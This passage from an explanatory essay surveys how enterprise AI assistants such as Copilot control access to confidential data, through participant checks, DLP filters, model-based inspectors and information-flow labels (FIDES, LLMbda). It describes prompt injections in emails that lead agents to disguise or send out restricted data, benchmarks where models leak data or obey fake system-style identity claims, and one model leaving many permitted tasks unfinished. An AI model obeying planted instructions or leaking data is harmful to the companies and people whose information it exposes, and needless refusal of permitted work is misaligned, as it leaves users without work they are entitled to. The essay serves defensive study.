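Even with perfect permissions, information can reach the wrong person, because Copilot checks only the person who asks and other people may read the answer. Suppose the company has now removed the analyst from the old group, so she can no longer open the board papers. She emails the finance director about the quarter, and the director asks Copilot to draft a reply. Because the director has access to the board papers, Copilot could include their figures in the reply to the analyst.

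Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that the software should check everyone involved. The paper comes from Microsoft. Under its rule, content may enter the model's context only if every participant has permission to see it, including everyone who will receive the answer. Let P be the set of participants and R(d) the set of people who may open document d. An answer may draw on documents d₁ to dₙ only if

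P ⊆ R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ),

that is, only if every participant is in the group of people who may open all of the documents. Suppose the director could use three documents for the reply, and that a sales manager may also receive it:

| Document | Who may open it | Allowed in a reply to the analyst | Allowed if the sales manager is copied in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board paper | Director | No | No |
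| Department budget | Director, analyst | Yes | No |
| Published results | Director, analyst, sales manager | Yes | Yes |

Only the director can read all three documents, so a text that drew on all of them could go to nobody else. Adding another recipient can only shrink the list of usable documents. If that person works outside the company, the list may include little besides public material.

This rule resembles the military rule against writing down, but uses lists of readers instead of levels. It also depends on those lists being accurate. If the analyst were still in the project group, R(board paper) would include her, and the director's assistant could send her the board's figures without breaking the rule. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and say that organisations must find and correct the errors.

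They prefer this check to filters on prompts or answers because, like a label rule, it gives the same result every time. An outsider can hide instructions in an email that lead the assistant to disguise confidential information in its reply, and a filter may not recognise the disguised information. If a document fails the check, an assistant that drafts for a person's approval may ask that person for explicit consent to use it, but an assistant that sends messages on its own must leave it out.

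So far, Microsoft has applied the principle in a product only for fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. Its Copilot Tuning service uses a method based on the rule that a person may use the model only if they may open every document in the training set. The company therefore has to choose between more users and more training documents, since a model for all staff can learn only from files that all staff may open. The rule remains a proposal for ordinary retrieval.

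An assistant's memory raises the same problem. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of privacy in group conversations, gives an assistant one owner's private memory and places the assistant in a chat with several people. Under the participant rule, that memory counts as a document only the owner can read, so the assistant could not use it in the group without the owner's consent.

### The exception in Teams channels

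The assistant Channel Agent answers questions in a channel, a shared conversation in Microsoft Teams. As of April 2026, Microsoft says that the agent checks the usage rights of the person who asks but not those of everyone in the channel. It may therefore summarise a file that some readers cannot open. The agent warns the person asking, and administrators can turn it off.

This often does no harm, because the agent uses files from the channel's own SharePoint folder and most members can open those. The risk comes from a file with narrower permissions than its folder, or from a meeting or group chat that includes people from outside the channel. If the director kept one restricted board paper in a finance channel and asked the agent about the quarter, everyone in the channel could read the reply.

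According to Microsoft's setup guide, the agent also asks the requester whether to share a response when other members lack access to a file, or when it can't tell whether they have access. The requester can read the response first. Bhatt and colleagues would also allow consent, but they would ask for it before the document enters the model's context. The agent's user approves a finished answer and has to recognise anything confidential in it.

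Microsoft's two pages also disagree about DLP. The setup guide says the agent won't use files that DLP policies block from AI use, while the compliance page says a DLP policy cannot stop it from summarising labelled files. The guide describes the agent as a preview, so the discrepancy may reflect a change in progress. An administrator would have to test which page is correct.

The agent avoids this risk with guests from outside the company by not working in channels that include them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels* (2026) called this "just silly", since companies that pay for Copilot are the ones likely to work with guests. Microsoft could instead check each file against each guest's permissions, as the participant rule requires, so that the agent could answer from material the guests are already allowed to open.

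### Files that people may read and assistants may not

Supporters of label rules object that permissions can't distinguish reading a file from letting an assistant process it. Even after the company has corrected every group, the director's assistant can still read everything the director can.

The usual reply is that few files need separate rules for reading and summarizing. For most files, anyone allowed to read the text may also have a summary of it, and the main danger is that the wrong person gets either one. A company can correct permissions everywhere, then use encryption without the EXTRACT right, or a DLP rule, for the few files that need separate rules. Microsoft's advice to reserve Double Key Encryption for the most sensitive data fits this view.

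The size of the remainder will vary. A law firm may have many documents that nobody should summarise, and a retailer very few. The reply is convincing in the analyst's case, because her problem disappears when the company removes her from the group. It doesn't help the director, and the company still has to mark the board papers so that the software can treat them differently. Labels are suitable for that, and staff are more likely to label a few hundred board papers correctly than every file the company owns.

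Fixing permissions first is harder to defend, because the IRS audits suggest that a large organisation can spend a decade on its permissions without finishing, and employees will be using assistants throughout. Such a company has reason to restrict its most sensitive sites or labels on the first day and correct the underlying permissions afterwards.

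## The case for inspecting content and answers

Suppose the analyst's company has labelled every board paper and removed her from the old project group. A colleague in finance then copies the quarter's margins into an unlabelled planning spreadsheet and saves it on a team site that she is meant to have access to for her ordinary work. When she asks the assistant about last quarter, it can find the margins in the spreadsheet, and no label rule or permission stops it.

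Employees make copies like this all day, so some restricted text will always lack a label. People who favour inspection want software to read the text whenever somebody uses it, whether in the prompt, the retrieved passages or the answer. For instance, the misplaced tax information on IRS sites lacked the correct label, but software could have searched it for taxpayer numbers.

Even a correct label covers a whole document. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of a personnel file that holds office addresses alongside performance reports. If the company withholds the file, the assistant can't provide the addresses, but if the company makes it available, a manager may see reports on another department's staff. An assistant can also combine several harmless passages into a sensitive conclusion. That conclusion first appears in the answer, so no source document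 has a label for it.

### Patterns, checksums and nearby words

The simplest kind of inspection looks for text with a recognisable form. Microsoft calls each form a *sensitive information type*. It supplies types for credit card, passport and social security numbers, among others, and organisations can define their own.

A detector for card numbers typically combines three tests. The first looks for a pattern, such as 16 digits in groups of four. The second is a checksum, a calculation that genuine card numbers satisfy. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, adds the two digits of any result above 9, and then adds up all the values. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, for a total of 30. Changing any one digit makes the number fail. But one in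 ten random 16-digit numbers passes, as do some order and parcel numbers, so the third test looks for nearby words such as "Visa" or "expiry date".

An administrator can choose what happens when a prompt to Copilot contains a match. An undated guide from Microsoft describes two actions, both in preview:

- **Block the prompt.** Copilot gives no answer and doesn't use the prompt for internal or web searches. The user receives a message that the request contains information the organisation has blocked.
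- **Block only the web search.** Copilot still answers from the organisation's own data, but doesn't send the prompt's contents to an outside search provider.

The second action suits an employee who types a customer's card number to ask about a disputed payment. The assistant can answer the question from internal records, so the number doesn't need to leave the company.

Neither action helps with the analyst's question, because she typed nothing sensitive. To protect the margins, software would have to inspect either the spreadsheet passage before it enters the context or the answer after it is generated. It would also need a pattern to look for, and a margin of 14% has no checksum to identify it. A custom type could list the code name of a planned merger, but it would miss a sentence that described the merger without using that name.

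Byun, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise*, measured how much harder inspection becomes without such names. They built an assistant for Korean car engineers that could ask an outside model for general background. A small language model, trained on 2,340 example queries, first decided whether a query was too sensitive to send. It caught 99.01% of the sensitive queries that named a project. When the test also included sensitive queries without project names, it caught 74.35% of all sensitive queries.

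The test had 101 sensitive queries with names and 90 without, so that overall figure implies that the filter caught only about 47% of the nameless ones. One nameless query, about why engineers must move a bracket on a car door, reveals a weakness in the design. An experienced engineer did little better on the mixed set, missing nearly a quarter of the sensitive queries (76.44% recall), which suggests that part of the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as sensitive.

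Software can also replace the sensitive part of a prompt instead of refusing the whole prompt. *SafeGPT* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an outside model for strategic advice on an unreleased project called OrionX. The filter detects the name by comparing the prompt with a map of the company's knowledge and replaces the name with a placeholder, and the model still writes a usable plan.

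In *TRAP*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested a similar substitution with private fields such as passport numbers. The software gave the model a key in place of each value and restored the value inside the tool that needed it, for instance to book a flight. This largely kept the values out of replies, with little loss of accuracy. Prompts that told the model to protect the fields also reduced leaks, but they lowered accuracy significantly. Substitution works when the model only has to pass a value along, so it wouldn't help a finance director who wants the assistant to compare this quarter's margins with last year's.

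### Redaction, alerts and logs

Redaction removes sensitive parts from an answer after the model has written it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting assistants that retrieve documents. Studies of leaked personal details typically used one filter to block prompts that looked like attempts to extract data and another to delete names and number patterns from the answer. Only half of this small group of studies reported a net improvement. One prompt filter blocked extraction attempts in English but still left leakage of 7.5% on Arabic queries and 17.5% on Swahili ones. An assistant prevented from copying a source word for word can still give the same facts in other words.

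A language model can edit an assistant's answers better than a list of patterns can. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether assistants reveal sensitive facts that they could piece together from earlier sessions. In one experiment, a second model edited the finished answers, but it could only delete exact words or substitute a standard refusal. Across six assistant designs, this cut the number of answers that disclosed a complete sensitive fact by about 99%.

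That editor had unusually good instructions, which specified who would receive each answer, for what purpose, and which kinds of information were prohibited. An editor without a rule about unpublished margins might leave them in the analyst's answer. Deleting exact words can also leave clues. If the editor removes "14%" from a sentence that also calls the margin the lowest in ten years, the analyst still learns something the board hasn't announced.

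Redaction, alerts and audit logs leave different amounts of damage to repair:

| Mechanism | What it can still prevent or repair | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before display | Keeps the deleted words from the reader | The model has received the text, and may already have used it in an email or another action |
| Alert | Lets someone close the access and ask recipients to delete copies before the information spreads further | The first reader already knows |
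| Audit log | Shows which items the assistant used and for whom, so the company can find the faulty site and other people affected | Everything that happened before someone examined the log |

An alert on the analyst's exchange would be useful a week before the results came out, because the company could move the spreadsheet and remind her that she mustn't trade its shares.

In Microsoft's products, the person who follows up an alert may need further access, because the role that lets someone edit Copilot's DLP rules and view AI content in the security dashboard does not let them read prompts and responses. This protects employees' privacy, but the person who manages the rule may be unable to check whether an answer contained the margins or only mentioned that the spreadsheet existed.

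### A model as inspector

Since patterns can't recognise a bracket with a design flaw, some researchers have a language model judge whether the user should receive the information. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built such a system from models small enough for a company to run itself. An administrator describes each role in ordinary language, and every request then goes through five stages:

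1. An input filter asks the model which roles could reasonably ask this question, and blocks the request if the user's role isn't among them.
2. The search adds the role to the query, which steers it towards suitable documents.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. A separate fact-checker blocks statements that the retrieved documents don't support.
5. An output filter asks the model whether the user's role may receive the answer.

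Real companies rarely share confidential files for research, so the team used 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which each class of character, such as wizards or clerics, can cast only certain spells. The 389 test queries consisted of 261 that the system should block, such as a wizard asking about a healing spell reserved for clerics, and 128 that it should allow.

With the best model, ARBITER reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision (the share of blocked requests that were forbidden) with recall (the share of forbidden requests that were blocked). A static filter that matched the user's class against each spell's tags scored 0.93 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the answers. Blocking every request would score about 0.80, because two-thirds of the queries were forbidden, so the gap between the two systems is larger than it looks. With the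 best model, the published precision and recall imply that ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden requests and the static filter about 5. Both wrongly refused roughly a quarter of the permitted ones.

Some of the static filter's errors occurred when the filter withheld the document but the model answered from its own knowledge of the game. This would matter less in an office, because a model is unlikely to have learned a company's unpublished margins in training. However, the test also favored the static filter by giving every spell a correct tag, and supporters of inspection expect companies to lack such complete tagging. The test shows that matching tags is safer when the tags are complete, but not which method is safer when many are missing. Lorenzo and colleagues also did not measure the delay that the extra stages add to each answer.

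### Teaching the assistant the access rules

An assistant that understood who may know what could read the whole personnel file and tell each manager only what that manager may know, so it would not need a separate inspector. The ACCESS DENIED INC benchmark of Fazlija and colleagues tests whether models can do this in an invented company with 45,233 employees. Each prompt gave the model the requested person's record, five other records, and two rules: all employees may see their own data, and the only others who may see it are their supervisor and the personnel department. The model had to give the requested detail or a fixed refusal.

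Seven models answered 10,500 questions each. Half of the main questions came from authorised users, so a model that gave every user an accurate answer would score 50%. The best model, Grok-2, scored 80.5%. It answered 95.5% of authorised requests correctly but refused only 65.5% of unauthorised ones. Llama 3.3 got 97.5% of authorised requests right but only 24.1% of unauthorised ones, because it handed over data so readily. Further questions included a false claim about the user's identity, formatted to look like the system's own instructions. No model handled much more than half of these correctly.

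Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, then tried to train the skill. They fine-tuned two compact Qwen3 models on 30,897 correct answers from the first study, and tested them on a new invented company. The smaller model improved more:

| Model | Correct overall | Authorised requests | Unauthorised requests | False identity claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
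| Qwen3-8B before training | 55.3% | 96.0% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 77.0% | 97.3% | 56.7% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 nano, not fine-tuned for the task | 74.7% | 98.8% | 50.6% | 1.9% |

After training, the model still failed on more than four in ten unauthorised requests, in a company with two rules and tidy records. It also lost 9.3 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning, but little on mathematics or on following instructions. A company could limit this loss by using the trained model only for sensitive work.

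The same paper proves that no assistant can prevent every inference. Let G be the number of values a secret could have, and p the average chance of guessing it correctly from facts that aren't secret. A snooper's advantage, on a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is certainty, can then reach at least

(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G).

If a company has four equally likely pay bands and a colleague's job title lets someone guess the band correctly 70% of the time, the advantage is (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. Labeling the salary file or having the assistant refuse every question about pay wouldn't reduce that advantage.

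*Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to adjust the detail of its answer to the user's role, rather than only answer or refuse. In an example close to the analyst's case, a model asked about quarterly performance should give an analyst the revenue trends, and an executive the margin targets and merger plans too. Training rewards detail suited to the role and penalises unauthorised facts, even if the model paraphrases or rounds them.

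In a simulated company, three small models that were only instructed to follow the policy leaked information in 43% to 49% of cases. After training, they leaked in 6% to 17%. Giving the instruction to stronger models did not close the gap, and neither did filtering the answers afterwards. A leak rate of 6% is still high for board papers, and a company that changed its policy might have to train the model again. The method also assumes that the user's role is correct, so it needs other defences against people who trick the model about their role.

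Current models do much better when they can look up the rules that apply. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models as agents with access to a simulated company's payments, customer records and mail. Each task had one version in which the requested action was permitted and one in which it was forbidden. In one task, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400 under a limit of 100,000, and a notice lowers the limit to 50,000. The lower limit is already in force in the forbidden version and takes effect later in the permitted one.

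GPT 6 Astra avoided prohibited actions in 99.1% of forbidden tasks, Gemini 4 in 98.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 96.3%. The lowest of the 12 models scored 62.7%. But the more cautious GPT 6 Astra left 15.8% of permitted tasks unfinished, compared with 5.8% for Gemini 4. These tasks differ too much from those in ACCESS DENIED INC to measure progress between the two tests, but the results show that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to today's best models. Models still differ widely on other tests too. On the disclosure-control part of *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on conflicting instructions, Gemma 4 31B scored 99.3 and Grok 4.20 scored 68.5.

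A controlled study of six models by Zhao and Lin bears more directly on unlabelled files. They removed the records that would have settled whether an action was allowed. On 27 matched tasks, agents took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs without those records and in 3.5% of runs where the records showed that the user had no permission. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken without the records. Outside those four, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and could be due to chance. The danger therefore varies by task, but in some tasks a model that obeys a clear prohibition will go ahead when it finds none, and it may do the same with an unlabelled spreadsheet of margins.

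### Who decides who may know

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a much better model should not decide who receives a document. The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory that judges a disclosure by the norms of its setting but doesn't supply those norms. US health privacy law, for instance, may limit who can see a clinical record without settling which nurse in a clinic should see a particular patient's. Someone accountable has to decide that, and a model can't find the decision by reading the record.

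One design places a fixed gate between the assistant and the documents. The gate compares the requester's role, setting and assigned patients or staff with the document's sensitivity class, its subject and the roles that may receive it. It blocks access unless every condition is met. Like a label rule, the decision doesn't depend on how the user words the question.

The team tested the gate on 105 invented clinical documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. With labels written by a person, the gate followed the policy every time, as it must by design. The team then had six language models, in seven configurations, write the labels. The models chose the right sensitivity class for 78% to 86% of documents and reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%. Because of these errors, the gate released 9 to 64 records that the policy withheld and blocked 26 to 100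 requests that the policy allowed.

One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But the models' labels were also inconsistent, which doesn't depend on that person's judgement. When each model labelled the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A majority vote over the five attempts didn't reliably help, and for one model it produced more improper disclosures than any single attempt.

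The researchers also gave the models 214 disclosures from court cases about US health privacy law. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the courts on 87.8% of them, but it permitted 11 of the 20 that the law prohibited. High overall accuracy can hide such failures when, as here, most of the disclosures are lawful or outside the law's scope.

Supporters of inspection can reply that a fixed gate has nothing to compare when a document has no label. A gate that refuses unlabelled files by default would withhold the planning spreadsheet from the analyst, along with every other unlabelled file, including harmless ones. A gate that allows unlabelled files would let the margins through. In either case, nobody has judged what the spreadsheet contains. When no person has classified a text or is likely to, a model's imperfect judgement is the only one available.

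Thornton and colleagues found that their models described documents much more reliably than they decided who should receive them. The researchers therefore propose that a model draft the description, an accountable person approve the list of recipients, and the gate enforce it, though they have not tested this arrangement. Approving a list for every file would bring back the labelling backlog, but the company could instead write rules for kinds of information. A model would recognise quarterly results in the spreadsheet, and a rule written by the finance director would restrict them to the directors and the finance team until publication.

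The model would then have to recognise the results correctly, with less help than the models had in the clinical test. Those models were given each document's type, such as a contract or a billing record, and for 19 of the 21 types every document had the same sensitivity class. A spreadsheet name like "planning_v3" doesn't indicate how sensitive the contents are.

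## The case for carrying labels along with the data

The planning spreadsheet is hard to protect because the margins lost their Highly Confidential label when a colleague copied them from a board paper. Supporters of a fourth approach would attach the label to the information, so that anything made from a Highly Confidential paper starts out Highly Confidential too.

Their best argument is that people use assistants to turn existing documents into summaries, emails and presentations, and a rule about labelled documents doesn't cover the new text. Suppose the company lets the finance director use the assistant on the board papers, and the director asks for a one-page summary. The summary contains the quarter's margins, but it is a new file and has no label unless someone or something adds one. If the director saves it on a shared site, the analyst's assistant can read it there, because the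 rule that protects the original applies only to labelled files. Withholding the papers from the director's assistant would prevent this, but the director would lose the summary. If the label carries over, the director can have the summary and the company can still restrict it.

Data can also leak through assistants that send emails or update records. Instructions planted in outside content have made assistants send out data that they were allowed to read. Checking permissions when the assistant reads the data can't stop this, because the user has permission to read it. The software can stop it by checking before the assistant sends anything, if it still has a record of where the text came from.

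### Combining labels

This approach uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data, updates them as data are combined, and checks them before data leave the system. Dorothy Denning, an American computer scientist, gave it a mathematical form in 1976. Bell and LaPadula's rules compare labels that files already have, while information-flow control also works out the labels of newly created data.

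To do so, it needs an order among the labels, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to". For the analyst's company the order is

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Confidential ⊑ Highly Confidential,

so text from a Public page may go into a Confidential report, but not the reverse. When software combines several pieces of data, it gives the result the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least strict label that is still at least as strict as every input. If an assistant reads a Public press release, a Confidential budget and a Highly Confidential board paper, its answer gets the label

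Public ⊔ Confidential ⊔ Highly Confidential = Highly Confidential.

An answer based only on the press release and the budget would be Confidential. Before an answer is sent out, for example in an email or a post on a shared site, the software checks whether the destination may receive data with that answer's label, as in the military rule against writing down to a lower level.

A label can also be a list of the people who may read something. A shorter list is then a stricter label, and the join is the set of people who appear on every list. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. Text made from both has the label

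{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

The check blocks the assistant from sending that text to D, because D may not read the first document. It also blocks sending it to A. The participant rule for group settings uses the same calculation to decide what may enter the context for a known audience, but here the label stays on the result and limits every later audience.

Checking a list of permitted readers catches some mistakes that checking levels misses. A board paper and a personnel file may both be Highly Confidential. A text that mixes them would then have the same level, which doesn't show that the personnel manager shouldn't see the material from the board paper.

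### FIDES, step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies this method to AI agents, which are assistants that can call tools such as a file search or an email program. Every piece of data has two labels. The confidentiality label records who may read it. The integrity label records whether it is trusted or an outsider could have tampered with it. Anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

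The context has a label as well, the join of the labels of everything in it. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to summarise the latest board paper and email the summary to the chair of the board:

1. The director's request enters the context, which FIDES treats by default as trusted and public.
2. A tool fetches the paper. It arrives with the label "trusted, directors only".
3. The software compares that label with the label of the context. The paper's is stricter, so the software stores the text in a variable, a named slot in memory, and shows the planner only the name. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses the next step, with the help of a language model.
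4. The planner asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is in the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, also labelled "directors only".
5. The planner calls the email tool, with the chair as the recipient and the second variable as the message.
6. The software checks the call. The chair is a director, so it fills in the summary and sends the email.

The planner's model has not received any figures. If the software had put the paper into the context at step 3, the "directors only" label would have applied to the context and to everything the model wrote afterwards, including a note to the caterers about lunch.

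The check at step 6 can use two policies. One requires that the decision to call the tool came from a trusted context, so that text planted in an email can't trigger a payment or a message. The other requires that everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it. A company can require both, or allow the call when either is met. Costa and colleagues reason that if a trusted request sends data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, the user probably meant to share it.

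That reasoning suits a company that mainly fears attackers better than one with a labelling policy. If satisfying either policy is enough, the director can tell the agent to send the margins to the analyst, and the email goes out because the request is trusted. To stop its own staff from sharing restricted data in haste, the company has to require the check on readers every time. That includes answers shown on screen, which FIDES exempts by default, though Costa and colleagues explain where to add the check. Even then, the label depends on an accurate list of readers. If the software takes its lists from permissions and the analyst is still in the old project group, she counts as someone who may read the board papers.

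For some requests, the planner needs information from the data itself. If the director asks the agent to check the morning's emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, the planner's next step depends on whether the emails contain one. FIDES can restrict the separate model to answering yes or no and pass only that answer to the planner. The label includes the form of the answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no drawn from an untrusted email and still refuse free text from the same email.

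### Benchmark results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated workspace, travel, banking and messaging programs, and 36 tasks in which an attacker tries to hijack the agent. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES, after the team removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

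The checks that made the basic agent safe also stopped it from completing many tasks. Without attacks or checks, it completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four programs. With the checks it completed 42%, because it read untrusted text early on and then could not act. FIDES completed 50% under the same checks. Its lead of 8 percentage points grew to 16 when both agents used o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Many of the remaining failures were intended. In several banking tasks, for instance, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

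Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates alone make such systems look worse than they are. In practice, agents without these guarantees ask a person to approve every important action. The team, also largely from Microsoft, therefore counted approvals. It built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES, told it which policy applied to each tool, and made it justify any decision to look inside a variable. The AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini were:

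| Agent | Tasks completed with no human approval | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with approval for every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels and checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

In a second benchmark, WASP, the agent must comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites where attackers have left instructions. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. But an agent can comment or upvote without reading anything an outsider wrote, so these tasks are close to ideal for a system that hides text.

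The approval counts assume that a person would approve every blocked step in a task that ended well. Nobody tested this with real people, who might approve the wrong steps or tire of being asked.

The evidence for sensitivity labels is thinner than these tables suggest. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers added them, and few companies could label their data as completely and consistently. In the 2025 tests, FIDES moved data into variables only when the data were untrusted, never because they were confidential. The experiments therefore show that carried labels can stop an outsider from steering an agent, and roughly how large the drawbacks are. They do not measure how much work an agent could finish in a company where half the useful files are Confidential.

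### What an action can reveal

A label on text doesn't cover everything a reader can learn. Suppose the director tells the agent to cancel the analyst's trip if the board paper shows a loss. The cancellation notice contains no words from the paper, but the analyst may still work out from it that the quarter went badly. The information reaches her through the agent's choice of action, which programmers call control flow.

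FIDES does not guard against this, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers data that move directly from one place to another. A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would require that secret data have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive, because an agent that had used a tool that might read something secret could no longer use any tool that might change something public.

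Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, accept that each of these choices is defensible but object to the result. Leaks through control flow can be made efficient, so it isn't safe to assume they stay small. They also criticise the allowance for short answers. When a yes or no drawn from restricted data passes the check, an auditor reviewing that run can't tell whether it was the harmless exception the designers intended or a real leak.

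Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The software also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. If the agent takes a step only because a secret condition was true, that step counts as secret. The program stops if such a step would alter a conversation labelled public. In the case of the cancelled trip, the decision would take on the board paper's label, and a booking tool that checked for that label would refuse to act.

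Garby and colleagues proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including programs that the model writes while the agent runs, and a computer checked the proof. The theorem has one standard exception, which is that an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the tools that matter.

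They then built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 75% of them. CaMeL, a similar earlier system, completed 67% with its policy checks off and 38% with them on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded, both in a task where the user had asked it to pay whatever a file specified. The agent had decided in advance to trust that file, and no label could have shown that its contents were false.

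The banking tasks suggest that an agent can remain useful under strict tracking, at least with 11 simulated tools. A company that connected such an agent to real email and file stores would have to trust that those systems supplied correct labels, and the theorem doesn't extend to those systems.

### Label inheritance in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a much simpler version of the idea, called label inheritance. When Copilot makes new content from labelled items, the content gets their highest-priority label. In an example from an undated Microsoft training page, a user drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential, and the proposal becomes Highly Confidential. The proposal also gets the label's protection settings, so if Highly Confidential encrypts files for a certain group, only that group can open it.

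This is the join for an ordered list of levels, and it doesn't combine lists of readers. Suppose the directors can read files labeled Highly Confidential, and only the sales team can read files labeled Confidential. All the directors can then read a document made from both, including directors who couldn't open the sales team's file.

Priority also decides what happens when the new text goes into a document that already has a label. According to Microsoft, an inherited label replaces a lower-priority label but not a higher-priority one, whether the existing label came from a person, an automatic rule or a default setting. Inheritance is stricter in this respect than Microsoft's other automatic labelling, which does not replace a label that someone chose by hand. An older version of Microsoft's guidance says users can replace an inherited label afterwards, or remove it if the organisation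 doesn't make labels compulsory.

Inheritance can fail in two ways, and the difference matters to anyone relying on it. In some cases Copilot withholds the text. In others the text arrives without the label:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The destination is read-only, or encrypted so that the user may not change its label | Copilot does not add the text |
| The administrator has not made the inherited label available to this user | Copilot does not add the text |
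| The source's author chose its permissions, or someone encrypted it separately from its label | The user can't send the content to the new item |
| The source has no label of its own but sits in a labelled site or team | No label to inherit |
| The source is a chat from a labelled Teams meeting | Copilot does not recognise the label |
| The source is an outside system connected to Copilot Chat | Copilot Chat does not recognise its labels or encryption |

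A sensitivity label on a calendar invitation covers the text but not the time or the guest list, so an assistant asked about Monday's meetings gives an unlabelled answer.

Microsoft has been closing some of these gaps. An April notice, Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026), announced that transcripts, recordings and shared notes would take on a meeting's label, with a preview planned for May and general availability for June. Administrators have to switch this feature on. Copilot Cowork also applies the highest-priority rule to the Word, PowerPoint and Outlook content it creates, and carries over visible markings such as footers.

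A larger change came on 1 July 2026. Inheritance already worked when someone drafted inside Word, PowerPoint or Outlook. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's release notes for that date extend it to whole files generated by Copilot, which the notes say had not inherited labels automatically before. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) gives the same account. Both draw on the same notes, so their agreement is not evidence that the feature works.

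Kusenberg, a German consultant, tested this by holding a conversation with Copilot about an invented acquisition, using made-up material labelled Highly Confidential, and asking for a report in Word. He never opened the label menu, but when he opened the finished file, it was labelled Highly Confidential. Copilot had also written that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly gives that statement no weight, because a model can write it whether or not it is true. The label shown in Word is evidence that the feature exists, but one successful run in September doesn't show what happens with mixed sources or when the label can't be applied.

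That last case is worth testing before a company depends on the feature. When someone drafts in Word and Copilot can't apply the label, it withholds the text. But when Copilot generates a file it can't label, it notifies the user, who is supposed to sort out the label before storing or sharing the file. A busy director may dismiss the message, leaving the company with an unlabelled summary of its board papers.

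None of this would have labelled the planning spreadsheet either, because the finance colleague copied the margins by hand and Copilot's label inheritance applies only to content that Copilot makes. Full information-flow control would need to track the numbers through every program that people use to copy them.

### Labels that only rise

The main objection to carrying labels predates most of the theory. In 1969 Clark Weissman described the security controls of ADEPT-50, a multi-user computer. It followed what became known as the high-water mark rule, under which a file, when opened, took on the highest security level the user had open at the time.

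Over time, everything in the system drifts towards the highest classification, even something as harmless as a shared dictionary. When a user writing a Confidential document looks up a word, the dictionary becomes Confidential. A lookup for a Secret report then makes it Secret, and one for the daily intelligence briefing makes it Top Secret. Most of the staff can no longer open the dictionary, even though nobody has written a secret into it.

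Language models make the drift worse. When an ordinary program adds up two columns, software can record which numbers went into the total. A model reads its whole context at once, and there is no simple way to tell which passages shaped a given sentence. The safe assumption is that every sentence it writes depends on everything it has read, so the output must carry the labels of all the inputs. A staff newsletter about parking becomes Highly Confidential if the assistant had one board paper with that label in its context.

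Under Copilot's rule, too, an inherited label can raise a document's label but never lower it, and the document may pass the higher label on when it later serves as a source for others. If the label also encrypts, colleagues can't open a harmless memo, and its author has a good reason to pick a lower label by hand. Staff who lower labels every week will do it without much thought when a memo does contain the margins.

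Researchers have three main answers, and each gives up something.

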